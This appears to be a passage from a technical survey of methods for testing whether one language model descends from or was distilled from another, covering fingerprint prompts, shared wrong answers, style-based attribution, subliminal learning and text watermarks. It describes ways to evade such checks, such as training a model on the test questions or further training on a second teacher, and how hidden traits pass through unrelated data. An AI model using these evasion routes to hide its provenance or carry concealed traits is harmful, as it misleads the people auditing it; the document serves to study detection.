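The calculation treats the controls as a fair sample of unrelated models. If the suspect and its supposed ancestor learned from similar data and none of the controls did, the suspect will agree with the ancestor more than any control does, even if it isn't descended from it. Using more prompts would not help, because it would only measure the same misleading difference more precisely. A tester needs controls from the same period, in the same languages and with similar training data, but such controls may not exist for a leading closed model.

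Further training can also hide a real relationship. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, argue that post-training and quantisation reduce agreement on random prompts too much for it to be a reliable test of ancestry. Most random prompts also have an obvious continuation, so agreement on them is weak evidence that two models are related.

### Prompts that reveal ancestry

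Hu and colleagues replace random prompts with artificial ones. They pick two tokens at random and use a search algorithm to find a string of text after which the base model gives one a slightly higher probability than the other. An unrelated model should rank the two tokens in the same order only by chance. The search also makes all other tokens unlikely, so that small changes to the weights do not make a third token the most likely. The tester then checks for how many of these prompts the suspect model ranks the two tokens as the base model does, either by reading the token probabilities or by sampling its output repeatedly.

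Hu and colleagues tested five base models with 463 post-trained and 230 quantised descendants, and reported high detection rates with almost no false positives. The descendants that the test missed tended to have lost much of their general ability, and the researchers attribute the misses to this damage rather than to a flaw in the test. Someone using the test to prove copying would still miss these cases.

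Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use ordinary multiple-choice questions, but choose them carefully. A question qualifies only if it meets four conditions.

- The source model gives the same answer however the tester rotates the options.
- It prefers that answer by a wide margin.
- The answer is wrong.
- Few unrelated models choose it.

The third condition matters because unrelated models can give the same correct answer if they both know it. The second should help the answer survive later training. Hu and colleagues look for near-ties between two tokens, while Zhang and colleagues discard them as too fragile.

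The tester asks the suspect the selected questions with the options in every rotation. The score is the share of replies that match the source's recorded answers, with unreadable replies counted as mismatches. In one example with Qwen-2.5-7B as the source, its post-trained version matched it on 32 of 40 random questions, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched it on 21. With selected questions, the post-trained version matched on 39 of 40 and Qwen3-1.7B on 10, which is the number expected from guessing among four options.

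Across 770 pairs of models drawn from 56 public models, Stemma detected 87.8 per cent of the related pairs with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of descent by about 88. In a further 1,260 pairs, where the models ran with different prompts and settings, it detected 93.5 per cent at the same false-positive rate. These are good results for a method that needs only text from the suspect model, though it also needs the source model's logits to select the questions.

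The 1 per cent is less certain than it looks, because it would correspond to fewer than eight pairs even if all 770 had been unrelated, and the models came from only seven family groups. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the suspect model's developer does not try to evade the test. A developer who learned the questions could train the model to answer them correctly.

### Several ancestors

A model made by merging or by repeated fine-tuning has more than one ancestor. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to find them all. Their method starts with a pool of candidates and measures each one's distance from the suspect, for example by how often their next tokens differ. It then tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain if all the candidates were equally distant. If so, it adds that candidate to the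 "provenance set" and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when the closest remaining candidate fails the test.

The researchers used 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both 96 per cent of the time and averaged 2.1 models. This implies about one wrongly named model for every six to ten sets.

The word "provable" in the title refers to a guarantee that, with enough prompts, the set will contain every true ancestor with at least the chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. This limits how often the method misses an ancestor, but it doesn't limit false positives in the same way, since a set containing all 50 candidates would also meet the guarantee.

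The null hypothesis also makes it risky to use the set as an accusation. It assumes that all candidates are equally distant from the suspect, which is hardly ever true of unrelated models. One of them will have training data more similar to the suspect's than the others do, and with enough prompts the test will detect the difference. If the pool contains no ancestor, the method may then name the most similar unrelated model. Qiu and colleagues suggest a safer use for such tools, which is screening followed by a more resource-intensive check.

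### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues' 2025 test uses no control models. They call it palimpsestic, after manuscripts in which older writing is still faintly visible beneath newer writing. Models tend to remember text seen late in training better than text seen early. If a developer shuffled the training data, the order is random, so what an independently trained model remembers should be unrelated to it.

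The developer takes texts from the training data, estimates the probability that the suspect model assigns to each, and checks whether texts from later in training tend to have higher probabilities. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the developer's training run. Under that hypothesis, the training order is random with respect to the suspect's probabilities, so the chance of any given correlation depends only on the shuffling. A correlation of only 0.02 across 100,000 texts would be more than six standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tests.

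A rival who trained on exactly the same texts would have used a different order, so the test would not flag the rival's model. Shared data therefore does not cause false positives here, though it can in a test with badly chosen controls. The evidence usually remained after ordinary fine-tuning. Among more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases.

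The test requires a record of the training order, which the developers of Pythia and OLMo published but most companies keep private. A company could use the test to look for descendants of its own model, but an outsider comparing two closed models could not. The test also works best when the suspect model's service returns token probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues have a version that uses only text and needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to repeat the last part of training several times with the data in a new order. A positive result means that the suspect model depends on the training run, which could in principle include distillation from the original model's answers.

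### Shared wrong answers

Li also looked for relationships between closed models, using the factual quiz for estimating parameter counts. The comparison uses the 400 questions on obscure facts in tiers 5 and 6. Two good models will answer many of the same questions correctly whether or not they are related. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, from rival companies, had an overlap of 0.56, meaning that both were correct on 56 per cent of the questions that at least one of them answered correctly.

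Li therefore also compares the models' errors. "Hallucination similarity" is the fraction of questions answered wrongly by both models on which they give the same wrong answer. Refusals do not count. Li treats a score of at least 0.30 as a sign of shared weights if the models also know many of the same facts. A score from 0.10 to 0.30 suggests descent, and a lower score suggests that the developer trained the newer model from scratch.

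| Pair | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro | 41 | 23 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 22 | 0 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 | 48 | 4 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 69 | 7 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 33 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 15 | 0 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 | 22 | 5 | 0.23 |
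| DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 | 21 | 7 | 0.33 |

Li concludes that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro share a base, that the DeepSeek models are successive versions of one base, and that Opus 4.1 is an update of Opus 4. Anthropic's description of Opus 4.1 supports the last conclusion. Li also interprets the low scores as a sign that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and the later Opus models came from new training runs, or at least from substantially changed bases.

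Each comparison behind these conclusions uses only 7 to 71 questions that both models got wrong. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro had given one fewer identical answer, their score would have fallen to 0.09 and their classification would have changed from "descent" to "trained afresh". GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had no matches out of 22, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 13 per cent, above the threshold for descent. Claude's counts are especially low because it often refuses to answer. Li calls the individual results suggestive and notes that outsiders cannot check them for closed models.

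The method does badly on pairs of models that are publicly known to be related. Li lists six such pairs, four of which have at least ten questions that both models missed. Three of those four score below 0.10, so the method would count them as unrelated. Nvidia's Nemotron 70B, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same wrong answer as its parent on 1 question out of 12. According to Li, this is because post-training changed how the model words its wrong answers. Nemotron Super 49B scored 0.03 against its parent, Llama 3.3 70B, and a later version of Nemotron Super 49B looked like a Qwen model in Bruckner's study.

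A low score is therefore poor evidence of a new pretraining run, because heavy post-training of the old base can also produce one. The claim about GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 remains open. Li's text also contradicts the detailed results on two pairs of models. The text describes Kimi K2.5 as a continuation of Kimi K2, but the detailed results label K2.5 as newly trained, and the two models gave the same wrong answer on only 1 of 44 questions. The text also says DeepSeek V3.1 is descended from V3, but the detailed results label the pair independent because the two models know too few of the same facts.

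### Whether unrelated models make different mistakes

High scores are useful only if unrelated models rarely make the same mistake. Most of Li's data supports this. Among pairs of models from different companies with at least ten jointly missed questions, the median similarity was 0.00 and the mean 0.02.

Nearly 40 cross-company pairs reached 0.30, Li's threshold for shared weights. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scored 0.50 with Llama 3 70B, 0.46 with GPT-4o, 0.40 with Mistral Small and 0.36 with Qwen-Max. GPT-5 scored 0.38 with xAI's Grok 4, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.42 with GPT-5. Taken literally, these scores would mean GPT-5 is more closely related to Grok 4 than to GPT-5.1, and Opus 4.7 is more closely related to GPT-5 than to Opus 4.6. Something other than shared weights is much more likely to have produced them.

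Models may share errors because they trained on the same web data. If a popular page gives the wrong founding year for a museum, every model trained on that page may repeat it. Synthetic data, text that developers generate with an existing model, can spread errors in the same way. Llama 3.1 70B scored at least 0.30 with Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-Max and several others. Li suggests that many developers used it to generate training text, which spread its characteristic errors to models whose makers never copied its weights. Li also suggests that ERNIE was trained on a mixture of several models' answers, a form of distillation.

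Another possible cause, which Li does not discuss in this context, is the ambiguous questions that Benjamin and Lawrence found in the quiz. If two well-informed models both describe another researcher with the same name as the intended one, the grader marks both wrong, and the comparison counts their answers as a shared hallucination. Li dropped such questions from the size estimates, but the comparison of errors still uses 400 questions, the full original number for the two tiers. ERNIE's four high scores could even come from the same five or six questions, in which case they are not four independent pieces of evidence.

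The strength of the evidence for a connection between GPT-5 and Grok 4 depends heavily on how often we assume unrelated models give the same wrong answer. The two models did so on 8 of the 21 questions they both missed. If unrelated models had a 2 per cent chance of matching on each question, independently of the others, the probability of at least 8 matches would be about 4 in a billion, which would be overwhelming evidence of a connection. If shared data raised the chance to 10 per cent, the probability would be about 6 in 10,000. Among 14,000 pairs that each missed 21 questions in common, we would then expect eight or nine to match at least 8 times by chance. Li accepts that neither this result nor the score of 0.32 between GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 can rule out an innocent explanation.

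Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by discarding questions on which unrelated models often choose the source's wrong answer. How well this works depends on which unrelated models they check. For example, an error that spread through a new collection of synthetic data would look distinctive if all of those models were older than the collection.

### Screening thousands of pairs

Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies. If none were related, a test with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would flag about 140 pairs. Suppose instead that 20 pairs were related and the test detected 87.8 per cent of related pairs, as Stemma does at that false-positive rate. It would flag about 18 related pairs and 140 unrelated ones, so a flagged pair would have about an 11 per cent chance of being related.

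Li's threshold of 0.30 is stricter than this in practice. It flagged nearly 40 of 14,000 pairs, about 0.3 per cent, and at least one flag reflects a real relationship, between Llama 3.1 70B and a DeepSeek model built on its successor. The rate is higher among pairs that the test could flag, because many pairs had fewer than ten jointly missed questions and so could not be flagged. Li also chose the thresholds after seeing the scores, so the same data cannot fairly estimate the error rate. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* shows how far performance can fall when researchers fix a threshold before collecting new data.

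The simplest correction for many comparisons is to divide the significance level by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 14,000 pairs below 5 per cent, each comparison needs a p-value below 0.05 / 14,000, or about 1 in 280,000. Kuditipudi and colleagues usually obtained p-values below this threshold. It would be hard to show that a test meets it if the test's false-positive rate is estimated from trials on unrelated models, because that would take about 840,000 unrelated pairs without a false alarm. The 201 models in Li's study make only 20,100 pairs, which are not independent because each model appears in 200 of them.

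A company that already suspects one rival makes only one comparison and needs no such correction. A tester who found a suspicious pair by screening can get closer to that position by retesting the pair on new questions. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, a second test would reduce 140 chance false alarms to one or two. It would not remove pairs that look alike because they were trained on the same web pages or synthetic data, since these models are likely to share mistakes on the new questions too.

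## Testing whether a model was trained on another model's answers

In distillation, one model (the student) is trained on the answers of another (the teacher) and can come to resemble it even if they share no weights. Distillation doesn't copy the teacher's weights, so the evidence is in how the student writes and the probabilities it assigns to the teacher's text.

### Kinds of distillation

The simplest way to distil a model is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's text answers. If the teacher is a reasoning model, the developer may also use its reasoning traces, the working it writes before each answer. Traces are much longer than the answers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 5,100 words with its reasoning and 284 without on one set of maths problems.

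The student can also learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which gives it more information than the single token the teacher sampled. The leading closed services no longer return enough probabilities for this, and some hide or summarise the model's reasoning, so outsiders who distil these models mostly have to train on their answers.

Distillation leaves fainter traces than copying weights because it only makes a different model, the student, more like its teacher, whereas a copy starts out identical to the original and then drifts from it. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen and Llama students became harder to tell apart from their teacher after training on its answers, but remained distinguishable.

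A student can be trained on a teacher's answers even if the student's developer did not set out to copy the teacher. The developer may have bought or downloaded synthetic data that someone else generated with the teacher. People also post chatbot answers on web pages, which later end up in pretraining data.

Synthetic data can reach a model through several intermediate projects. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traced the published documentation of four open model releases and found 1,060 dependencies on other models and datasets, in chains of up to eight steps. For example, the fine-tuning data for the research model DR Tulu leads back to Claude Sonnet 3.7 through another project, ScholarQA. The developers themselves had not known about some of the dependencies. The true number is probably higher, since the search covered only what developers had documented.

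### Models that name another company

Models often identify themselves as another company's product, but this is the weakest evidence of distillation. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named different companies depending on how the researchers asked.

Several of these cases have explanations other than secret distillation:

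- A model from the Allen Institute for AI named OpenAI, but the institute has openly used GPT-4o's answers to fine-tune its OLMo 2 models.
- A model from TNG Tech named DeepSeek. TNG is known for merging DeepSeek's openly released weights, so the name could come from descent.
- Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI", which is not one of the leading developers. The model may have made the name up.

Ordinary web text can also cause the confusion. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes a related error, in which a model gives another service's links or documentation as its own, and attributes it to general training data that mentions popular services.

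*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) counts how often a model misidentifies itself when given prompts designed to bypass its training about its own identity. These prompts elicit more false names, but they don't show how those names got into the training data. A correct name is also weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on another model's answers, because a developer can teach a model its own name with a few examples.

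### Style and phrasing

Some models repeat conspicuous phrases or formatting. Rawat and colleagues found numbered step headings in all 200 of Llama 3.3 70B's answers to a set of maths questions, and "Let's solve this step by step" in 66 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. A model trained on such answers may pick up these patterns, but its developer can suppress them by giving the model that writes the answers detailed formatting instructions.

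Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught You That?* that grammatical patterns identify a model's teacher better than shared phrases, which are unreliable. A student model tends to use the patterns its teacher uses most, even when the words differ. For example, "Let me start" and "Let me check" share a verb-pronoun-verb pattern.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, turned this into a method called SCOUT, which needs only text.

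1. The tester asks the student and each candidate teacher the same 200 questions and keeps the first 2,000 characters of every answer.
2. Software labels each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five labels. A candidate's average counts form its profile.
3. The tester discards the 15 per cent of patterns that vary least between candidates.
4. For each candidate, the tester calculates

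Z = (student's distance from the profile − other candidates' average distance from it) / spread of those distances

The candidate with the lowest Z is the likely teacher. If the second-lowest Z is almost as low, the tester draws no conclusion. Subtracting the average prevents a candidate from having the lowest Z just because its style is close to every model's.

Jang and colleagues tried SCOUT on 12 public models that other groups had built from students of DeepSeek-R1. Given ten candidate teachers, SCOUT picked R1 for all 12 models on each of four question sets, and it did not pick R1 for the two base models from before the distillation. The researchers also trained their own students, and SCOUT identified the teacher of 18 out of 19 maths students and 15 out of 19 conversation students. When they removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT never accepted a wrong one.

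Even with no errors in 19 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 15 per cent. The results also depend heavily on the share of patterns discarded. When 25 per cent were discarded instead of 15, SCOUT accepted a wrong teacher for at least 13 of the 19 maths students, and on one conversation set it picked R1 for only one of the 12 public models. A tester examining an unfamiliar model could not be sure which setting was right.

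Identifying the teacher is also harder when the candidates include closely related models. When Jang and colleagues added six other R1-derived models, SCOUT went from picking R1 for all seven students to picking it for only one.

### Comparing the student with an earlier version

Rawat and colleagues compare the student with a reference model, which should be as similar to the student as possible without having learned from the suspected teacher. The reference is usually an earlier version of the student, such as the base model that the developer fine-tuned or an earlier release in the same family.

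The tester collects each candidate teacher's answers to public questions and measures the student's and the reference's loss on them, where a lower loss means better prediction. The score for each answer is

score = reference's loss − student's loss

Suppose the average losses on two candidates' answers are as follows.

| Candidate | Reference's loss | Student's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
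| Teacher B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The student predicts B's text better than A's, but so does the reference, which suggests that B's text is easier to predict in general. Training improved the student's predictions of A's text much more than its predictions of B's, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

To test this, Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on about 1,000 answers from each of three teachers, using two sets of maths questions. They kept the 19 students that improved. Given four candidate teachers, the method identified the right one for all 19 students. Using the student's loss alone identified the right teacher for 2 of the 7 students taught by Llama 3.3 70B and for none of the other 12. In one trial, the method identified each of the three teachers after training on 32 answers.

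It also identified DeepSeek-R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of seven public models known to have been trained on R1's answers. The testers did not know the prompts used to generate the training data or how the models' developers had filtered it.

This near-perfect record depends on favourable conditions. When given only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, the method identified none of the public students. This seriously limits its use for closed teachers that hide their reasoning. When the teacher had followed unusual formatting instructions, the method was right for only two of four students. Adding examples of the student's own writing to the candidates' prompts raised this to three.

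The test's results also depend on the reference model and the questions. Jang and colleagues repeated the test on their 12 R1-derived models. With maths questions, it identified R1 as the source for all 12 when the reference was the original base model, but for only three when the reference had already learned from R1. With conversation questions and the original base model as the reference, it identified R1 for none of the 12 on one question set and for four on another.

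The method also requires the probabilities that the student and reference models assign to text the tester supplies. The tester can usually get these from a model with open weights, but not from a service that returns only the text it generates.

### Attribution and detection

Picking the best candidate always identifies some model as the teacher, even if the student learned from none of the candidates. Rawat and colleagues therefore use two statistical tests.

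The attribution test starts with a named teacher and counts the questions on which that teacher scores highest among the candidates. Under the null hypothesis, each candidate is equally likely to score highest, so with 200 questions and four candidates, the named teacher should do so on about 50. The p-value was below 10⁻⁷⁰ for all 19 students in the experiment.

These tiny p-values do not show that distillation took place. The null hypothesis has the same weakness as in Qiu and colleagues' provenance test, because one candidate will usually be closest even if none was the teacher. The test is useful only if there is already good reason to think one of the candidates was the teacher.

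The detection test is meant for cases where the true teacher may not be among the candidates. It checks whether the margin, the gap between the two highest average scores, is significantly above a threshold learned from other students. It multiplies the p-value by K − 1 to correct for choosing the best candidate. The test reports distillation only if the result is significant on both question sets and the same teacher comes first on each.

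This test did much worse than teacher identification. It detected 13 of the 19 students, including all 12 taught by reasoning models but only one of the seven taught by Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers then removed the true teacher from the candidates.

| Threshold learned from | Students detected | Wrong teacher named after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Other students, same teachers included | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
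| Students of other teachers only | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

For a teacher that wasn't used to set the threshold, a positive result would multiply the odds that the identified teacher was correct by only about 2.6. When Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 19 students of their own, the test detected 11 and identified a wrong teacher for 10 under the stricter conditions.

All the student models in Rawat and colleagues' detection trials had learned from a teacher, so the false positives are cases where the test identified the wrong teacher. The trials did not measure how often the test would flag a model that had not been distilled.

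### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three well-known cases where the answer is uncertain. One team member works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and has an interest in the results.

The clearest result is for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The reference model was QwQ-32B-Preview, from November 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and QwQ-32B followed in March. R1 had the highest score on both question sets, well ahead of the next candidate. The dates and the close relation between QwQ-32B and the reference model make it plausible that QwQ-32B learned from R1's answers. This would not imply misconduct, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that permits distillation.

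For DeepSeek-R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview scored near the top. The reference, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, is a much older and smaller model than DeepSeek-R1, so the score also reflects their other differences. Because o1 often uses special characters such as "•", the researchers added a check in which they scored its text both as written and with each special character replaced by a plain code. If the student has learned o1's habits, the replacement should make the text harder for it to predict, relative to the reference.

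The resulting gap was 0.06 to 0.07 for four students trained on o1's answers and at most 0.04 for models thought to be unrelated to o1. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.94, about 13 times the largest gap for a known student. Either much more training on o1's text or the old reference could produce such a gap, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, has no suitable earlier version to use as the reference, so the test used GPT-2 XL from 2019. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview scored highest. Both may have learned from o1, which OpenAI could also have used to train GPT-OSS, so the ranking could reflect a common source. Rawat and colleagues call this conclusion highly uncertain and describe all three of their investigations as preliminary.

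### Several teachers and later training

Leading models probably learn from many sources, but Rawat and colleagues validated their tests only on students with one teacher, used in the last stage of training. Their detection test could easily fail with two teachers. If both had influenced the student equally, the margin between their scores would be too small to count as evidence. Li suspected that a mixture of teachers explained why Baidu's ERNIE shares wrong answers with several other models.

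A student model can show traces of two teachers when the tester knows which teachers to look for. The developers of Dream-7B trained it on answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jang and colleagues, who knew this in advance and had the base model for comparison, found that its style moved towards both.

Training a model on a second teacher's answers can make the first teacher harder to identify. Jang and colleagues took students of one teacher and trained them on 800 answers from a different one, in 36 combinations. SCOUT picked the new teacher in 16 cases after 40 of these answers, and in all 36 after 200. In a separate experiment with 1,000 new answers, they removed the second teacher from the candidates to see whether the first could still be identified. By the end of training, SCOUT identified it in 6 of 18 cases, no better than guessing. By then, Rawat and colleagues' method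 had switched to the second teacher in 14 of the 18.

This suggests that a little further training on a second teacher's answers could evade detection. Students lost a median of 10.5 percentage points on the maths benchmark GSM8K when the second teacher was weaker, but improved when it was stronger. Both rounds of training were small, and a teacher's traces might be much harder to overwrite after training on millions of its answers.

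Other kinds of later training erase less of the teacher's trace. Ten of the 12 R1-derived models had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any new R1 answers, and SCOUT still identified R1. A watermark in the teacher's text can pass to a student, though *Watermark Basins* (2026) notes that later training on clean data weakens it in the student's outputs.

### Testers with more access

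*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for identifying a student model's teacher when the tester has the student's weights but can only query the candidate teachers. For image classifiers, the method uses the weights to generate artificial images that the student classifies with confidence, then checks which teacher's outputs match the student's most closely. With 100 images, it identified the correct teacher in up to 89 per cent of cases with four candidates on a simple image dataset, and up to 79 per cent with three on a harder one. A version for image generators identified the teachers of all ten public student models. The paper reports no tests on language models.

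Their work does show how detection depends on the teacher's influence. The classifiers learned by minimising

(1 − λ) × error on the true labels + λ × difference from the teacher

where λ is a number from 0 to 1. When λ was below about 0.5, a student could be no closer to its teacher than to an independently trained model, and the method failed.

The teacher's owner may have a log of the prompts that a suspected rival sent. In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) use such prompts to train 50 small models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers from another source, then measure which group the suspect resembles. The test identified every distilled suspect and flagged no independent one. Evidence from single prompts was weak, but adding up the evidence from 500 prompts separated the two groups completely.

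This trial included models that had not been distilled, unlike the trials of the reference-based method. With 50 independent models, however, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. The experiment used one teacher and one base model, and none of the undistilled models had been trained on a different teacher's reasoning. A model tested in practice might have been, and the test might confuse the two teachers. Paraphrasing the teacher's text before training weakened the signal, although the test still flagged the students trained on it.

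### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can sometimes pick up a trait that is not visible in its training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one version, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a teacher that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue number sequences. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too, although the data never mentions them. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. Cloud and colleagues also showed it in a small Qwen model, and other researchers found it in a small Gemma model.

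Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally did not pass between models with different base models. The numbers seem to contain slight statistical patterns that affect only a student with the same base model as the teacher. A developer who filters out every mention of a trait may therefore still pass it on to another model with the same base. But a company that gave its model a secret preference could not expect that preference to appear in a rival's student with a different base.

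The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the originals unchanged. If this is right, subliminal learning may not occur when a developer retrains all the weights. The explanation is hard to check for the OpenAI models because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

### Amount, route and intent

A positive result is weak evidence of how much a student learned from its teacher. Rawat and colleagues could identify a teacher after 32 answers, and they found that the size of the score depends far more on the teacher than on the student. The result also doesn't measure how much the student benefited. Their method identified the teacher of all 19 students, although the students' gains on GSM8K ranged from 0.3 to 15 percentage points.

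*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* combines its count of false identities with a measure of how similar two models' answers are. Together these measure resemblance, which could be high even if the student gained no ability. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) comes closer to measuring the teacher's contribution. It compares the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled student give to each part of an answer. If the teacher gives a step a much higher probability than the original student does, the method attributes that step to the teacher. But the distilled student may be using the teacher's wording to solve a problem it could already solve.

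None of these methods estimates what share of a student's ability came from its teacher. The direct test is to train the same student again without the teacher's answers and compare the two models. For a leading closed model, only the developer could do this, and the result would depend on what data replaced those answers.

How the answers reached the developer is just as hard to establish. Rawat and colleagues tested their method on seven public student models. DeepSeek made six of them itself, and another group made the seventh, s1.1-32B, from a dataset of R1's answers. The method picked R1 for all seven, so it could not distinguish DeepSeek's own students from the other group's. It would probably also pick R1 if a developer had bought R1's answers without knowing where they came from. To show intent in a dispute such as the one over Kimi K3, an accuser needs evidence from outside the models,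 such as account records that connect the developer to large numbers of suspicious prompts.

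## Watermarks and planted fingerprints

Unrelated models can resemble each other in style or in their wrong answers, and nobody knows exactly how often this happens. A developer can avoid this problem by marking its own model. If it chooses the mark at random, it can calculate how likely an unrelated text or model is to match by chance. A watermark marks the text a model generates, while a planted fingerprint is a secret behaviour that the developer trains into the model.

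### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the best-known design. Before choosing each token, the service combines a secret key with the preceding token or tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It adds a fixed bonus to the logit of every green token and then samples as usual. The lists change with the preceding tokens, so the watermark doesn't favour the same words throughout the text.

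Suppose the bonus is 2, and the model considers two words equally likely, one green and one red. The bonus multiplies the green word's odds by *e*², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50 to 88 per cent. If the model had given the red word a probability of 99 per cent, the green word's would rise only from 1 to 7 per cent. The watermark is therefore strong where many wordings would do and weak where only one is right. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia".

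The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recreates the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green. Text written without the key should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 / 7.1, or 4.2. Chance would produce a score that high about once in 90,000 passages.

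Short passages give much weaker evidence. If a passage had only 50 tokens and 65 per cent were again green, z would be 2.1, and about 1 in 60 unmarked passages would score at least that high.

### SynthID-Text and its relatives

The green-list bonus distorts the model's probabilities by making green tokens come up more often than they otherwise would. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, avoids this on average by changing only the source of the randomness. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes the method as a knockout tournament with one round for each secret key. In each round, that round's key, the preceding tokens and the candidate token determine whether the candidate gets a 0 or a 1. A 1 beats a 0, and the service breaks ties at random.

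Suppose there are two keys, so the service draws four candidates from the model's own distribution. After "The train was", it draws "late", "full", "late" and "early". The first key gives "full" a 1 and the others a 0, so "full" beats the first "late". The second "late" ties with "early", and the service picks "early" at random. The second key gives "full" a 1 and "early" a 0, so the service outputs "full".

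SynthID-Text's detector recalculates the values that the watermarking keys assign to a text's tokens and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. The words the watermark favours depend on the keys and the preceding tokens, but averaged over all possible keys, each word is as likely as it was without the watermark. To preserve this property over a whole answer, SynthID-Text applies the watermark after a given sequence of tokens only the first time that sequence occurs.

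A related design, Gumbel-max, uses the key to give every token a number R between 0 and 1. It outputs the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. A token with a probability of 0.5 and an R of 0.8 scores 0.64, and a token with a probability of 0.1 would need an R above 0.956 to beat it. Averaged over keys, this selects each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling would, but the same prompt always produces the same answer. To restore variety, Meta's *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) switches randomly between two keys. OpenAI's textGrain instead limits how far the key determines each choice, which weakens the signal in exchange for variety (*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, 2026).

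### Developers that have confirmed a text watermark

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (November 2025) listed Google as watermarking its models' text and OpenAI as not doing so, and found no text watermark at Anthropic. The EU AI Act has since begun to require providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable form, and all three companies now confirm that they use a watermark. The table draws on the companies' own statements, The Decoder, and Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026).

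| Developer | Method | Text covered | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini app and website | Approved journalists, media professionals and researchers, as of November 2025 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, such as regulators and independent researchers, and some companies |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and API customers who switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

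*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that about 190 organisations, including Meta and Microsoft, have signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI-generated content. The code accepts watermarking as one of several techniques, so signing it does not confirm that a company watermarks text. Meta's publication of TextSeal also does not confirm that Meta does so.

A rival collecting a model's answers for distillation would probably use an API, which lets other software use the model. Claude's watermark covers API output, although Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that six older models may not carry it reliably when a customer changes the sampling settings. OpenAI watermarks API output only when the customer asks for it, so it could not rely on the watermark to catch a rival copying its model.

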